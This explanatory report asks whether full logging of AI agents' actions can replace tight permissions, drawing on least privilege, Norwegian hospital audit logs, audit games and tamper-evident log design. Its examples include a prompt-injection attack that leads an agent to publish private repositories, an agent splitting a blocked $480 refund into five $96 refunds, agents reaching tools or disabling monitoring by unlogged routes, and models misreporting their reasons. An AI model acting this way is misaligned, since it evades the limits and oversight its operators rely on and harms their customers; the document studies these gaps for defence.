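# Can complete logging of AI agents' actions justify giving them broad access?

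## What does it mean to let logging stand in for tight permissions?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools, such as running a program, changing a file or sending a message. A company that uses agents has to decide what they may access. It can also log their actions in far more detail than it could log an employee's. Some conclude that these logs can make up for missing restrictions, so the company can grant broad permissions and have a reviewer find and correct any problems afterwards.

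### How an agent works and what its log contains

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) defines agents as "software systems that use data and algorithms to autonomously perform tasks". Agents usually run in a loop. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe a system that takes in instructions, fetches further context from other resources, processes what it finds, possibly acts, and returns a response. The loop may repeat many times, giving the model new data each time.

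A tool call is a request the agent makes to a program or service. The model often writes out its reasoning before and between calls, and this text is the reasoning trace. A trajectory is the whole sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results in one run. The action log is the stored record of the tool calls, their results and, where available, the reasoning traces.

Suppose a company runs an operations agent that can read internal documents, edit code, change the live database that customers' accounts depend on, email customers and issue refunds. A support manager tells it that several customers have complained of double charges, and asks it to find the cause and fix the problem. The agent searches the support tickets, looks up duplicate payments in the database and traces them to a fault in the billing code. It corrects the code, deletes the duplicate records, refunds the customers and emails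 them. The log might contain a few dozen tool calls, including the exact text of every database query and the amount of every refund, along with the reasoning that led the model to the billing code.

An ordinary company can keep logs of this kind. In *Beyond Zero*, which describes Google's plans for access control, Valente and Zalewski (2026) list prompts, execution plans and tool invocations among the records that a security system can collect from agents. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock wants each entry to identify the task, the person the agent acted for, the operation, the data it touched and the outcome. The entry should also distinguish reading data from changing it, because an agent that has read ten thousand records poses a very different risk from one that has modified them. A human operations manager doing the same job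 would leave emails and database changes, but rarely a written explanation of why each step followed from the last.

### Least privilege, role access and the agent in between

Giving AI agents broad access would relax least privilege, one of eight design principles for secure systems that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It requires every program and every user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A privilege, or permission, is a particular form of allowed access, such as the right to read a file or to write to it. Their main reason for the principle was to limit the damage from an accident or error to what the faulty program could reach. Another reason was that when someone suspects misuse of a permission, investigators have to examine only the few programs that held it. Broad access would increase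 the number of programs to examine, which would make a log harder to review.

The rule is workable for a conventional program because the program's job is fixed. A nightly backup program reads files and copies them to one place. It never needs to install software, so its owner withholds that permission.

People's jobs are less regular. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of an airline where a reservations clerk may make and cancel bookings, while boarding staff may also print the passenger list. These permissions are set for the whole job rather than for each task, an arrangement known as role access. Noyan (2026) explains in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that companies settled for it because changing a person's permissions for every task would take too much time and coordination. As a result, many permissions go unused. Parkinson, Wang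 and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's analysis of cloud services in which accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held.

The operations agent is software, like the backup program, but it handles whatever comes up, as an employee does. When the manager passed on the complaints, nobody knew whether the cause was the code, the database or customers misreading their bills, so nobody could have listed the permissions the job would need. Booth and colleagues asked industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces the problem to the flexibility that makes agents useful, which tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and credentials at the start.

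Role access suits an agent no better. An employee uses surplus permissions at human speed, if at all. Silverlock points out that an agent with access to a database and the internet can copy out a whole table before a control tuned to human behaviour has finished sampling. Agents also act on text they read while working, which an outsider may have planted. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a code-hosting service, through a common type of access token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository (a project's store of code) that the user can access. To summarise the open issues of one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools. In a reported attack on this kind of set-up, an instruction hidden in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A read-only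 token for the single repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task, repairing a failed build, requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository.

The example depends on the agent's reach, meaning everything its permissions would let it read, change or destroy, whether or not the task requires it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) restates least privilege with this in mind, saying that an agent should have only the minimum access its current task and context require, and that this minimum should change as the task does. This version keeps the principle without relying on a fixed list of permissions. It leaves open how to tell, partway through a task, that the agent now needs access to something new, such as the production database.

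### Preventive, detective and compensating controls

A preventive control stops an error or abuse before it happens. Examples include withholding the refund permission and adding a gate, a check that a proposed action must pass before the system carries it out. A detective control reveals the error or abuse during or after the event. After-the-fact review is a detective control in which people or models examine the action log once the agent has acted. According to *Preventative and Detective Controls*, SUNY New Paltz's guide for its staff, preventive controls take major design effort but little spending later, while detective controls are a continuous and often costly expense. Logging is a continuing expense too, because people or models have to examine the log to detect anything.

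A compensating control is a substitute for a safeguard that the organisation does not apply. Under NIST's glossary entry for *compensating security control*, the substitute must give "equivalent or comparable protection". Individual standards add formal tests of their own. A company that lets logging stand in for tight permissions replaces a preventive control, narrow permissions, with a detective one, the reviewed log, and claims to be about as safe.

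Security teams relied on logging in place of tight permissions long before they had AI agents, and some now doubt that this works for agents. deSouza (2025) collected forecasts from Google Cloud's security staff in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*. One of them, the adviser Bill Reid, wrote that broad permissions backed by detective controls may have been acceptable in the past but may no longer be enough, given the speed of automated action. Valente and Zalewski likewise want to move from investigating actions afterward to evaluating them as they happen.

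### The case for broad access

The case for broad access starts from people's failure to predict what an agent will need. If the company had confined its operations agent to support tickets, someone would have had to give it access to the database, then the code, then the payment system, all in one morning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about Anthropic's programming agent, describes the same burden with sandboxes, which are closed environments that isolate an agent's tools from everything else. Sandboxes are safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

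Noyan's experiment somewhat weakens this part of the case. An agent's task usually arrives as written text, so software can read it and estimate the permissions required. Noyan trained a small language model to do this on 500 invented tasks from a fictional company, choosing among 15 permissions, and tested it on 100 more. Noyan measured exposure relative to an agent that held all 15, giving riskier permissions more weight. Limiting the agent to its department's role removed 27.9% of that exposure, and adding the prediction for each task raised the figure to 84.4%. But at the recommended setting, the model withheld at least one necessary permission from 21% of the test tasks, which would have stalled them. Noyan had set a limit of 10% beforehand as the standard for deployment. All the tasks were legitimate, so the experiment did not test how the model would handle a description written to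 deceive it. Prediction is evidently possible to a useful degree, but a job like the double charges, whose needs emerge only along the way, is likely to be harder to predict.

An agent could instead ask for each permission as the need arises. Claude Code long did this by default, requesting approval for every file change and command, but Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this prevents users from starting a large task and walking away. People also stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. The same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they could refuse when they were attentive. Anthropic also commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and a clearly dangerous command replaced the ordinary prompt once in each session. Only 143 testers (13.6%)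 rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, but the decline within a session is consistent with fatigue.

Outside the study, many users had opted out of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written standing rules to let commands through, most of them so broad that they allowed anything. "An approval that is always granted is not a control," Silverlock writes. An honest system of wide permissions and careful review looks rather good compared with a person who clicks "yes" all day. But the comparison is limited, because Anthropic used its figures to argue for an automated check before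 each action. The figures are evidence against asking a human every time, not against all checks before an action.

The case for broad access is more than a complaint about friction because an agent works through software, which can record each request. The company already trusts its human head of operations with the same documents, code, database, mailing list and refunds, with much less evidence of what that person does with them. If it accepts that risk, the argument goes, it should accept the risk of an agent whose every step it can replay. This leaves aside how well the arrangement has worked with people.

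The log can also help to set the permissions. Silverlock proposes a regular review in which a permission that has gone unused over many successful runs becomes a candidate for removal, and a refusal that keeps causing work to fail becomes a reason to consider widening access. In *The Agent Access Model*, the agent works within strict limits from its first task, and the log serves only to adjust the limits for later ones. The company might extend this idea by giving the operations agent broad access at first, watching what it uses for a few months, and removing the rest, but Silverlock does not propose this.

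### Five premises

Saltzer and Schroeder considered a version of this idea called compromise recording, in which a mechanism that reliably records a breach replaces a more elaborate one that prevents it. They compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get at the papers only by damaging the cabinet, which the next person to use it will notice. Sometimes detecting the breach is enough. For example, an army that learns its tactical plan has leaked can make the stolen plan worthless by drawing up a different one. They found the approach rare in computing because it was difficult to guarantee that anyone would discover the breach, and a clever attacker could undo both the damage and the internal record of it.

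For an agent's log to do the work of tight permissions, five things have to be true together:

1. The record is complete, and nobody can alter it, the agent included.
2. Someone reads it, whether a person or a monitor, which is a program or model that examines an agent's behaviour and flags what looks wrong.
3. The reader judges it correctly, recognising harmful actions as harmful.
4. The finding comes in time. The detection delay, from the harmful action to the moment when a responsible person or system recognises it, is short enough for a response to matter.
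5. The harm can then be repaired or, failing that, prevented from recurring.

Suppose the operations agent's search for duplicate payments was slightly too broad, so the agent deleted some valid payments along with the duplicates and sent refunds to 400 customers the company owed nothing. The log has to contain the query and the list of deleted rows, in a form the agent could not have edited. (Booth and colleagues still list tamper-proof logging of actions and intent among their open questions.) A reviewer has to open this trajectory, among all the others from the same week, and see that the query is wrong, even though it closely resembles a correct one and the agent justified it in the accompanying reasoning trace. The reviewer has to catch the error before other work builds on the damaged records. The company then needs a copy of the deleted payments and a way to get its money back.

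The argument depends on all five premises, so modest weaknesses add up. If each premise independently held 90% of the time, all five would hold in about 59% of cases. Withholding a permission doesn't depend on them, because an agent that cannot issue refunds won't issue any, no matter who reads the log. But someone else would then have had to send the money on the morning of the double charges.

The fifth premise also covers both reversing a mistake and preventing its recurrence. Restoring the deleted payments puts the company back where it was. Correcting the agent so that it never repeats the mistake protects later customers but does nothing for those already harmed. Preventing a recurrence can therefore replace a restriction only where the company, and everyone else affected, can bear the first loss.

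## How has broad access with later audit worked for people?

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have discussed when it is safe to give people broad access and check later how they used it. Hospitals use this approach on a large scale, because a doctor who cannot open a patient's record in an emergency may do more harm than one who opens it without a good reason.

### Proposals to allow first and check later

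Saltzer and Schroeder took compromise recording, the idea behind their padlocked filing cabinet, from the protection of physical property. Their computing example was a system that records when someone last used each file. If nobody can tamper with the record and the system reports it to the file's owner, the owner may discover an intrusion. It matters that the report goes to the owner, because an owner who was on holiday on Tuesday would know immediately that someone else used the file that day, while an administrator would have to ask.

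*Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) describes optimistic access control, which lets users exceed their normal permissions, subject to later correction. Povey complained that security systems rarely consider the risk of refusing access. Suppose someone arrives early to print a proposal before a deadline, finds that the printer's settings have changed, and cannot reach the administrator. The usual rules forbid users to edit the settings, so this person misses the deadline. Povey distinguished three kinds of action: legitimate ones, which the rules already allow; dangerous ones, which the system should always block; and questionable ones, which go beyond a user's normal permissions but may have a good reason behind them. The system allows and records the questionable actions, and an administrator later reverses any that were unjustified.

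Povey assumed that users would generally behave well and seldom need questionable actions, and that an administrator could repair the damage. Even so, the optimistic system restricts access a good deal. It runs an action only if someone has already certified a second action that returns the data to a valid state, and only for users whom it has identified and an administrator has authorised. It must also record everything needed to reconstruct and reverse each action in a log that users cannot alter.

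Povey built a prototype for the Unix operating system and found a gap that the log could not close. A user might briefly loosen the protection on an important file, such as the password file. The administrator could restore the protection afterwards but would never be sure what the user had done in the meantime. After building the prototype, Povey called least privilege "sagely advice". Povey thought optimistic access unsuitable for accounting, where the risk of fraud outweighed the convenience, but possibly right for urgent, collaborative work such as health care. The health care suggestion fits badly with Povey's own conditions, because much of the harm in a hospital's records system comes from people reading records they shouldn't, which no later action can undo.

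Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues argued in *Information Accountability* (2007) that debates about privacy and copyright had concentrated too much on restricting access to information. They wanted systems that reveal how people use information, so that others can hold them to account. The 2008 version gives the example of Alice, whose young child has a severe chronic illness. She buys books about the illness and joins online support groups. An employer then rejects her, and she suspects that a background check marked her as likely to incur high health costs. The article attributes the harm to the employer's decision, not to the bookseller or chat service that disclosed her interests, since Alice may even want people to know of her interest in the illness. It concludes that the rules should govern what the employer does with the information.

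The article's main precedent is the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Credit bureaus may collect and analyse data about consumers almost without limit, but others may use the results only for decisions about credit or employment. Consumers can see their own data. A lender that refuses a loan must identify the data behind the refusal, and a bureau that fails to correct an error faces heavy penalties. The article described the Act as a success over some 40 years.

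Like the owner of Saltzer and Schroeder's file, a consumer who has just been refused a loan has a reason to check the data and can tell whether it is wrong. The article also deals mostly with information that is already public or easy to infer, which access controls can no longer protect. Its argument is much weaker for an agent that can delete payments, because the company can still withhold that permission and the deletion itself does the harm.

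The article relies on people following rules because they expect consequences for breaking them. This is plausible, but a summary of a research grant on the subject, in the grants database Grantome, still lists it as a "key hypothesis to be tested". Hospitals have partly tested it.

### Emergency override in hospitals

Care is often unpredictable and hard to fit to strict rules, as Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains, so clinicians need a way round the access controls. Security specialists call this "breaking the glass", after the glass cover on a fire alarm. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to electronic patient records, describes how it works in a system that many of the country's hospitals use:

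1. A nurse tries to open a patient's record. The software checks whether a decision about the patient's care, such as a referral or an admission to the nurse's ward, gives the nurse a reason to see it. If so, the record opens.
2. If not, the nurse can choose a reason from a list, such as an enquiry from the patient's relatives, and the record opens. This general override covers legitimate needs that the rules failed to foresee.
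3. In an emergency, the nurse can use a stronger override, which requires a written explanation and opens nearly all of the patient's medical data. Some hospital systems also ask for the password again, set a time limit, or open only one part of the record at a time.
4. The software enters each override in a separate log, so that someone can examine it later.

*Fact sheet 14*, guidance for the Norwegian health sector, requires hospitals to follow up every use of emergency access as a nonconformity, a departure from normal procedure that someone has to look into.

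Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital records system and concluded that staff used overrides too often, and in too many places, for them to count as exceptions. Haigh, Payne and Epstein (2007), reporting on Rostad's talk in *Review of the ACSAC, the Annual Security Applications Conference*, wrote that about 25% of accesses were overrides, concentrated in certain wards. Hystad summarises a later study in which Rostad analysed one month of records from eight hospitals in central Norway. Staff used the general override 54,096 times, or 17% of all accesses, and the emergency override 67 times.

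Eight hospitals can look into 67 emergencies a month one by one, as the guidance demands, but reviewing the general overrides at five minutes each would take about 4,500 hours, or a month's work for nearly 30 full-time reviewers. Rostad and Edsberg judged an audit for misuse infeasible partly because of the log's size and partly because the stated reasons were so often stock phrases or uninformative. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, a project that Hystad cites found that a third of the staff who overrode most often did not consciously choose among the listed reasons. Of 17 frequent users interviewed for the project, about half found the step irritating and the rest said that one gets used to it. They clicked through the safeguard, much like the programmers who approve nearly every permission prompt.

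Some staff did misuse their access. Hystad cites a survey of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers in which 17.6% admitted having read patients' information at least once without a professional reason. In another survey, of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, 13.6% admitted it. People tend to under-report their own misconduct, so the true shares may be higher. Logging evidently did not stop these people, but neither survey had a comparison group without logging, so we cannot tell from them how many others it did stop.

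Logging also discouraged some reading that would have helped patients. In the larger survey, 5.1% of respondents had at least once avoided information they ought to have read because the log would show that they had read it. In the Oslo survey, 14.7% agreed at least partly that the thought of the log had kept them from reading such information.

Reviewers can handle more accesses if software screens the log first. In a pilot at Oslo University Hospital, completed in 2012, the project team drew up 17 patterns that might indicate snooping and tested eight. The software scored about 7.3 million accesses by how far they departed from normal use. It gave 150 of them an especially high score, and managers followed up 29 of those. This made the workload manageable, but the figures don't show how many improper accesses had unremarkable scores. A nurse who snoops on a neighbour who is a patient on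 the nurse's own ward may leave the same trace as a nurse treating that neighbour.

Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, searched the log for accesses with an innocent explanation instead of suspicious ones. Much of the explanation is already in the hospital's database. For example, a patient's appointment with a doctor explains why that doctor opened the record. Their algorithms discovered common patterns of this kind, along with groups of staff who regularly work together. The method explained more than 94% of accesses in data from the University of Michigan Health System. Even so, 6% of a log the size of Oslo's would be about 440,000 accesses. An appointment also shows only that the doctor had a reason to open the record, and the doctor might still misuse the information in it.

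Norwegian hospitals used their logs to defend wide permissions. Hystad cites a 2008 report by the country's data protection authority on organisations that claimed logging protected privacy well enough to justify wide access, since working out what each user needed would take too much effort. The argument for giving AI agents broad access is almost the same. In practice, the hospitals mostly made spot checks, or looked at the log when a patient asked or was well known. After inspecting the Bergen hospital trust, the national health supervision authority listed the low risk of being caught and punished among the causes of poor access control.

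The problem persisted in 2014, when Hystad asked users and administrators about newer software that ties access to decisions about a patient's care. Staff still needed overrides so often that the logs grew long, and nobody followed them up systematically. One hospital trust had granted wider ordinary access than it wanted, partly because staff found frequent overrides cumbersome. Wider access would reduce overrides, but the accesses that no longer required one would also be missing from the log that reviewers were most likely to check.

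Strict limits have drawbacks too. In the survey of 395 staff, 26.5% said that missing access had kept them from doing parts of their job. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, compare too little access to a denial of service, an attack that makes a system unusable. The hospitals' logs could also help improve the access rules. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons pointed to needs that the ordinary rules should have covered, and they thought that better-structured logs could help hospitals rely less on overrides. This resembles Silverlock's proposal to use agents' logs to adjust their permissions.

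### When the prospect of an audit deters

Ordinary companies also give employees more access than they need. Schneier's *Real-World Access Control* reports an estimate by a researcher named Johnson that 50% to 90% of employees in large organisations have too much access. Companies so rarely take access back that Johnson could predict how long people had worked at a firm from how much access they had. Johnson's remedy was to let employees raise their own access easily, then audit what they do and penalise abuse.

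Such a system works only if the penalties deter. In the simplest model, a person who is tempted to misuse access compares the gain with the expected penalty, and an audit deters when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from misuse.

Deterrence depends on how likely people think they are to be caught, which may differ from the true chance. If reviewers can miss misuse in the accesses they inspect, the true chance is also lower than the share of accesses inspected.

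An organisation with few inspectors has to decide where to send them. *Audit Games* (Blocki et al., 2013) models this decision as a game between an auditor and a potential violator. The auditor commits to a penalty and a probability of inspecting each target. The violator knows this plan and picks the most rewarding target. Harsh penalties also have drawbacks for the organisation, so the auditor cannot just raise the penalty until every violation becomes unattractive.

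Suppose a hospital's staff make 10,000 overrides a month, of which 1,000 concern well-known patients. A look at a well-known patient's record is worth $350 to a curious employee, and a look at anyone else's is worth $20. Getting caught costs the employee $5,000. The hospital can inspect 120 overrides a month. Suppose also, for now, that its inspectors recognise every case of misuse they see.

| Inspection plan | Expected penalty, ordinary patient (gain $20) | Expected penalty, well-known patient (gain $350) |
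|---|---|---|
| 120 spread evenly over all overrides | $60: deters | $60: fails |
| All 120 on well-known patients | $0: fails | $600: deters |
| 40 on ordinary, 80 on well-known patients | $22: deters | $400: deters |

The divided plan deters both kinds of snooping with the same number of inspections by giving each group just enough. If the inspectors recognised misuse only half the time, the expected penalties would drop to $11 and $200, and neither would deter snooping. The second row resembles what the Norwegian hospitals did when they concentrated on prominent patients. That approach gives little protection to an ordinary patient whose former partner works on another ward, unless the patient asks to see the log. Norwegian law gives patients this right, and they may recognise a name that an auditor would not.

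### What carries over to agents

The company in the earlier example has many reasons besides the log to trust its head of operations. It interviewed the person and checked references before choosing them, colleagues would notice odd behaviour, and dismissal would damage the person's career. *Information Accountability* itself attributes most compliance to social systems that often make following the rules easier than breaking them, with records reviewed afterwards for the rare violations. Broad access for employees is therefore weaker evidence for logging than it first appears.

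A company can stop, retrain or replace an AI agent, any of which may prevent the next incident, but it cannot dismiss or sue one. It has no assurance that the prospect of retraining will restrain a model as the prospect of dismissal restrains a nurse. If developers train a model to respect the limits of its task, the training restrains it, and the log helps them check and improve that training. Deterrence would not prevent two common kinds of failure in any case. An agent that deletes valid payments through a badly written query is making a mistake, and people make mistakes under audit too. An outsider who plants instructions in a document that the agent reads stands to gain and has no reason to fear the company's discipline.

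The penalty can instead fall on the company that owns the agent, as the Fair Credit Reporting Act made credit bureaus pay for failing to correct errors. The deterrence condition then applies to the company, which compares what it saves through broad access with what it expects to pay for the damage. This gives it good reason to limit its agents' permissions or review their logs carefully. But consumers usually know when a lender has refused them a loan, whereas someone whose data an agent has leaked may never find out. If the only evidence is in the company's own log, whether outsiders learn of the harm depends on the company's willingness to check the log and disclose what it finds.

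Agents running on the same model are also more likely than staff to make the same mistakes. If 1,000 employees each have a 1% chance of misreading a new refund rule, about ten will misread it, probably in different ways, and their colleagues may correct them. A thousand runs of one model are likely to interpret the rule the same way, so nearly all of them may be right or nearly all wrong. An attacker who finds a text that misleads one copy can try it on all the others.

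Shared faults do make sampling more informative. If a fault appears in 5% of runs, a reviewer who reads 60 runs at random has about a 95% chance of seeing it, and a single correction to the model may fix every copy. Disciplining one nurse does much less to change the others. The advantage disappears for rare faults. If a fault appears in one run in 10,000, the reviewer has only a 0.6% chance of seeing it in 60 runs, and a planted instruction may well be that rare.

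Agents' biggest advantage over hospital staff is that they can easily write a detailed explanation for each access, though a reviewer may not be able to believe it. Hospital staff resented giving reasons and soon stopped thinking about them. A company could also apply Fabbri and LeFevre's method to its operations agent by matching each customer record the agent opens to a support ticket that explains why.

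Employees have a claim to some privacy at work, and the Norwegian surveys suggest that close monitoring can keep them from doing their jobs properly. An agent's claim to privacy is much weaker, so a company can more easily justify recording everything it does, though the log will still contain personal information about customers and staff. The log can also be more complete than a hospital's, which stops when a nurse closes the record and misses anything the nurse later tells a friend. An agent can pass information on only through its replies and its tools, so a company that controls all of these could in principle record every disclosure.

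## How much of what an agent does can be recorded?

The contents of an agent's log depend mostly on the harness, which *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) defines as all the code that runs between one call to the model and the next. The model only produces text. The harness finds the tool calls in that text, runs them and returns the results. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to write the log too, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

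### One refund, from proposal to effect

Take one refund from the double-charge job, $49 to a customer who paid twice. A thorough harness writes something down at each step:

1. The support manager's request arrives. The harness stores the text, the sender and the time.
2. The model has read the customer's ticket and found two matching payments in the database. It proposes a call to the refund tool. The harness stores the proposal, any reasoning trace, and references to the two earlier results.
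3. The harness establishes whose authority the agent is using. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, this can involve up to five parties: the person who asked, the company that set up the agent, the agent, any sub-agent it hands work to, and the tool. The harness stores their identities and the permission in force, here refunds of up to $100.
4. A policy check compares the refund with the company's rules and allows it. The harness stores the rule and the decision.
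5. The harness sends the request to the payment provider and stores its exact arguments, meaning the payment number and the amount.
6. The provider replies that it has accepted the refund, and the harness stores the reply. The money reaches the customer some days later, outside the harness's view.

Few logs contain all of this. The best-known common format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a record for each tool call. The table compares a full record of the $49 refund with the fields in that definition.

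| Content | Sample entry | OpenTelemetry's tool-call record |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | execute_tool | Required |
| Tool | issue_refund | Recommended |
| Call number | call_0412 | Recommended if available |
| Arguments | payment 88213, $49.00 | Only if the company opts in |
| Result | accepted, refund R-5571 | Only if the company opts in |
| Requested by | support manager, ticket 2207 | No field |
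| Permission in force | refunds up to $100 | No field |
| Policy decision | allowed under rule 14 | No field |
| Earlier results used | call_0398, call_0405 | No field |

A company that keeps the defaults would learn that its agent issued a refund, but not to whom or for how much. OpenTelemetry also advises against recording instructions, user messages and model outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. These defaults suit the format's usual users, engineers who want to know why a service failed. TinyFish, a software company, points out that the fields for an agent's name and version identify the software that ran, but an auditor also needs to know who authorised it and within what limits. Companies can add their own fields, though other firms' tools may not be able to process them. The database company Greptime (2026) also noted that the format's conventions for AI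 were still marked as in development in May 2026, and that every recent release had changed them.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish between an action that appears in the log and one that an auditor can reconstruct from it. The default record of the refund shows the action but doesn't let an auditor reconstruct it. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field the log lacks, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it contains. For example, if refunds above $100 require a manager's approval, a million entries that record amounts but not approvals cannot show whether the agent obeyed. This gap is common. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that ran existing agent logs through a rule-checking program. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so for any rule that depended on earlier events, the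 program could do little more than flag risky types of action.

Failed attempts are also worth recording. Suppose the agent proposes a refund of $480, the policy check blocks it for exceeding the $100 limit, and the agent then issues five refunds of $96. Each one is within the limit, so a reviewer can recognise them as a way round it only if the log includes the blocked attempt or at least links the five refunds to one another. Nian and colleagues found that retries, approvals and handovers between agents were among the things current tools most often left out.

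### Actions that leave no entry

Even a harness that records every tool call in full can miss most of what happens. Suppose the operations agent writes a program to clean up the duplicates and runs it. The log contains one command, but the program may delete 3,000 database rows and contact the payment provider 400 times, and none of those actions passes through the harness. If the agent wrote the program through a logged tool, a reviewer can read the code and work out roughly what it did. But the outcome also depended on what was in the database when the program ran, and the program may have downloaded further code that nobody kept.

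Delegation causes a similar problem. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that hands a task to a second agent, which uses another supplier's add-on to call an outside service. The log records that the second agent made the call, but not that the first agent began the task or how the second chose that add-on. If the service returns confidential data, the company can identify the agent that received it but may not be able to establish whose instruction led to the call.

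Other effects occur on systems that belong to someone else. The log can contain the email the agent sent, but not the copies its recipient forwarded. Nian and colleagues add that people routinely paste agents' output into reports and tickets, which removes the information about where it came from. They also say that when several companies' systems are involved, each company may hold only part of the record.

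Some actions bypass the logging layer. Under OpenTelemetry's convention, developers should add records by hand for any tool that automatic logging does not cover, so a tool they forget leaves no entries. An agent that can run arbitrary commands and read the payment provider's password can also contact the provider directly, without using the refund tool. It may do so without intending to hide anything, for example because the refund tool returned an error and it tried another way.

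A log of an agent's actions can also omit what caused them. When a long task fills the space available for a model's input, the harness replaces older material with a summary, which is called compaction. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which compaction methods kept, on average, only 17% of the constraints that users had set. If the manager had written "don't refund anyone before Friday" and the summary dropped it, a log of tool calls would make the agent appear to ignore an instruction that it no longer had. They also cite a case involving the working data that a server keeps between requests to save computation. Researchers cancelled part of a task and removed its text from the model's input, but the server had kept the working data. In 25 of 63 cases, this leftover data changed a decision that it should not have affected, and the text of the request would not have explained the change.

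Shah and Kathrotia propose writing a log entry whenever information moves: when the agent reads something, when the harness compacts it, when the agent saves it to long-term memory, and when the harness undoes a step. They tested this on 240 runs with deliberately introduced faults. The extra entries helped locate the causes and caught violations that logs of tool calls alone missed. The simple checks, which don't need a model, took microseconds.

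These gaps weaken the idea that logging can replace restrictions, because narrow permissions are part of what makes a log complete. An agent with only three tools, all of them logged, has few ways to act unrecorded, but one with a command line, an internet connection and a set of passwords has many. The company can close some of the gaps without narrowing what the agent may do, for instance by forcing all network traffic through a gateway that records it. But that is still a restriction, and someone has to set it up and maintain it for each new system the agent uses.

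### Recording at the level of the operating system

The operating system can record some of what the harness misses. To open a file, start another program or use the network, a program must send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. If the kernel logs these requests, the log will show the clean-up program's activity, even though the harness recorded only the command that started it.

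*AgentSight* (2025) does this with eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. The kernel first checks that each program will finish and will not corrupt memory, which makes eBPF suitable for live systems. *AgentSight* captures the agent's encrypted network traffic in readable form, including its exchanges with the model, which give some indication of its purpose. It also records system calls, which show what the agent and its programs did on the machine. The paper describes the overhead as minimal. *AgentLoupe* (2026) takes a related approach, using labels inside the kernel to tie events to their causes.

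Linking the two streams is hard because system calls reveal little about the purpose of an action. A kernel record might show that a program opened a certain file and sent 40 kilobytes to a certain address, but not whether the data was a routine report or a customer list. One ordinary command can also produce thousands of such entries. Kernel logging covers only the machine it runs on, so if the agent starts a job on a rented server, the company needs monitoring there as well. An agent with administrator rights could also switch the monitoring off, perhaps while trying to fix a slow machine.

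The company can find some missing entries by comparing its log with records that other parties keep. If the payment provider's monthly statement lists 400 refunds and the agent's log contains 12, either the agent issued the others by an unlogged route or somebody else issued them. This comparison works well for payments because both sides record them, but less well for data that the agent read and passed on, because the recipient has no reason to tell the company about it.

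### Protecting the log from alteration

A log is poor evidence if the agent can edit it. An agent with broad access to the company's servers may well be able to reach the log files, and could damage them by accident while clearing disk space. Shah and Kathrotia therefore have the harness keep the log in a separate store that the agent cannot modify. A company has to withhold permission to modify the log even if it grants the agent every other permission.

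A hash chain protects against other people, and against mistakes in setting up the store. A hash function turns any piece of data into a number of fixed length, called its hash. The same data always gives the same hash and, with a good function, nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, contents of entry *n*).

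In a version simple enough to check by hand, H multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the refund in dollars and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 7.

| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 31 × 7 + 40 = 257 | 257 |
| 2 | $520 | 31 × 257 + 520 = 8,487 | 487 |
| 3 | $60 | 31 × 487 + 60 = 15,157 | 157 |

Suppose someone wants to disguise the $520 refund as $52. If they change only the amount, an auditor who recalculates entry 2's hash gets 019 instead of the logged 487. If they also change the 487 to 019, entry 3's hash is wrong, because it should now be 649. They have to recalculate the hash of every later entry, after which the chain is consistent again and ends in 649.

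To catch this, the auditor needs a copy of the original final hash, 157, from somewhere the forger could not reach. For example, a company can send its latest hash to an outside party every hour. The auditor can also use this copy to detect whether someone has cut entries off the end, which the chain alone would not show because a chain that stops at entry 2 is still consistent. Alternatively, the harness can add a digital signature to each entry, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Nian and colleagues rank logs at four levels: no protection, entries that nobody can delete or reorder, a hash chain, and signed entries. Only two of the earlier approaches they reviewed offered any way to detect alteration.

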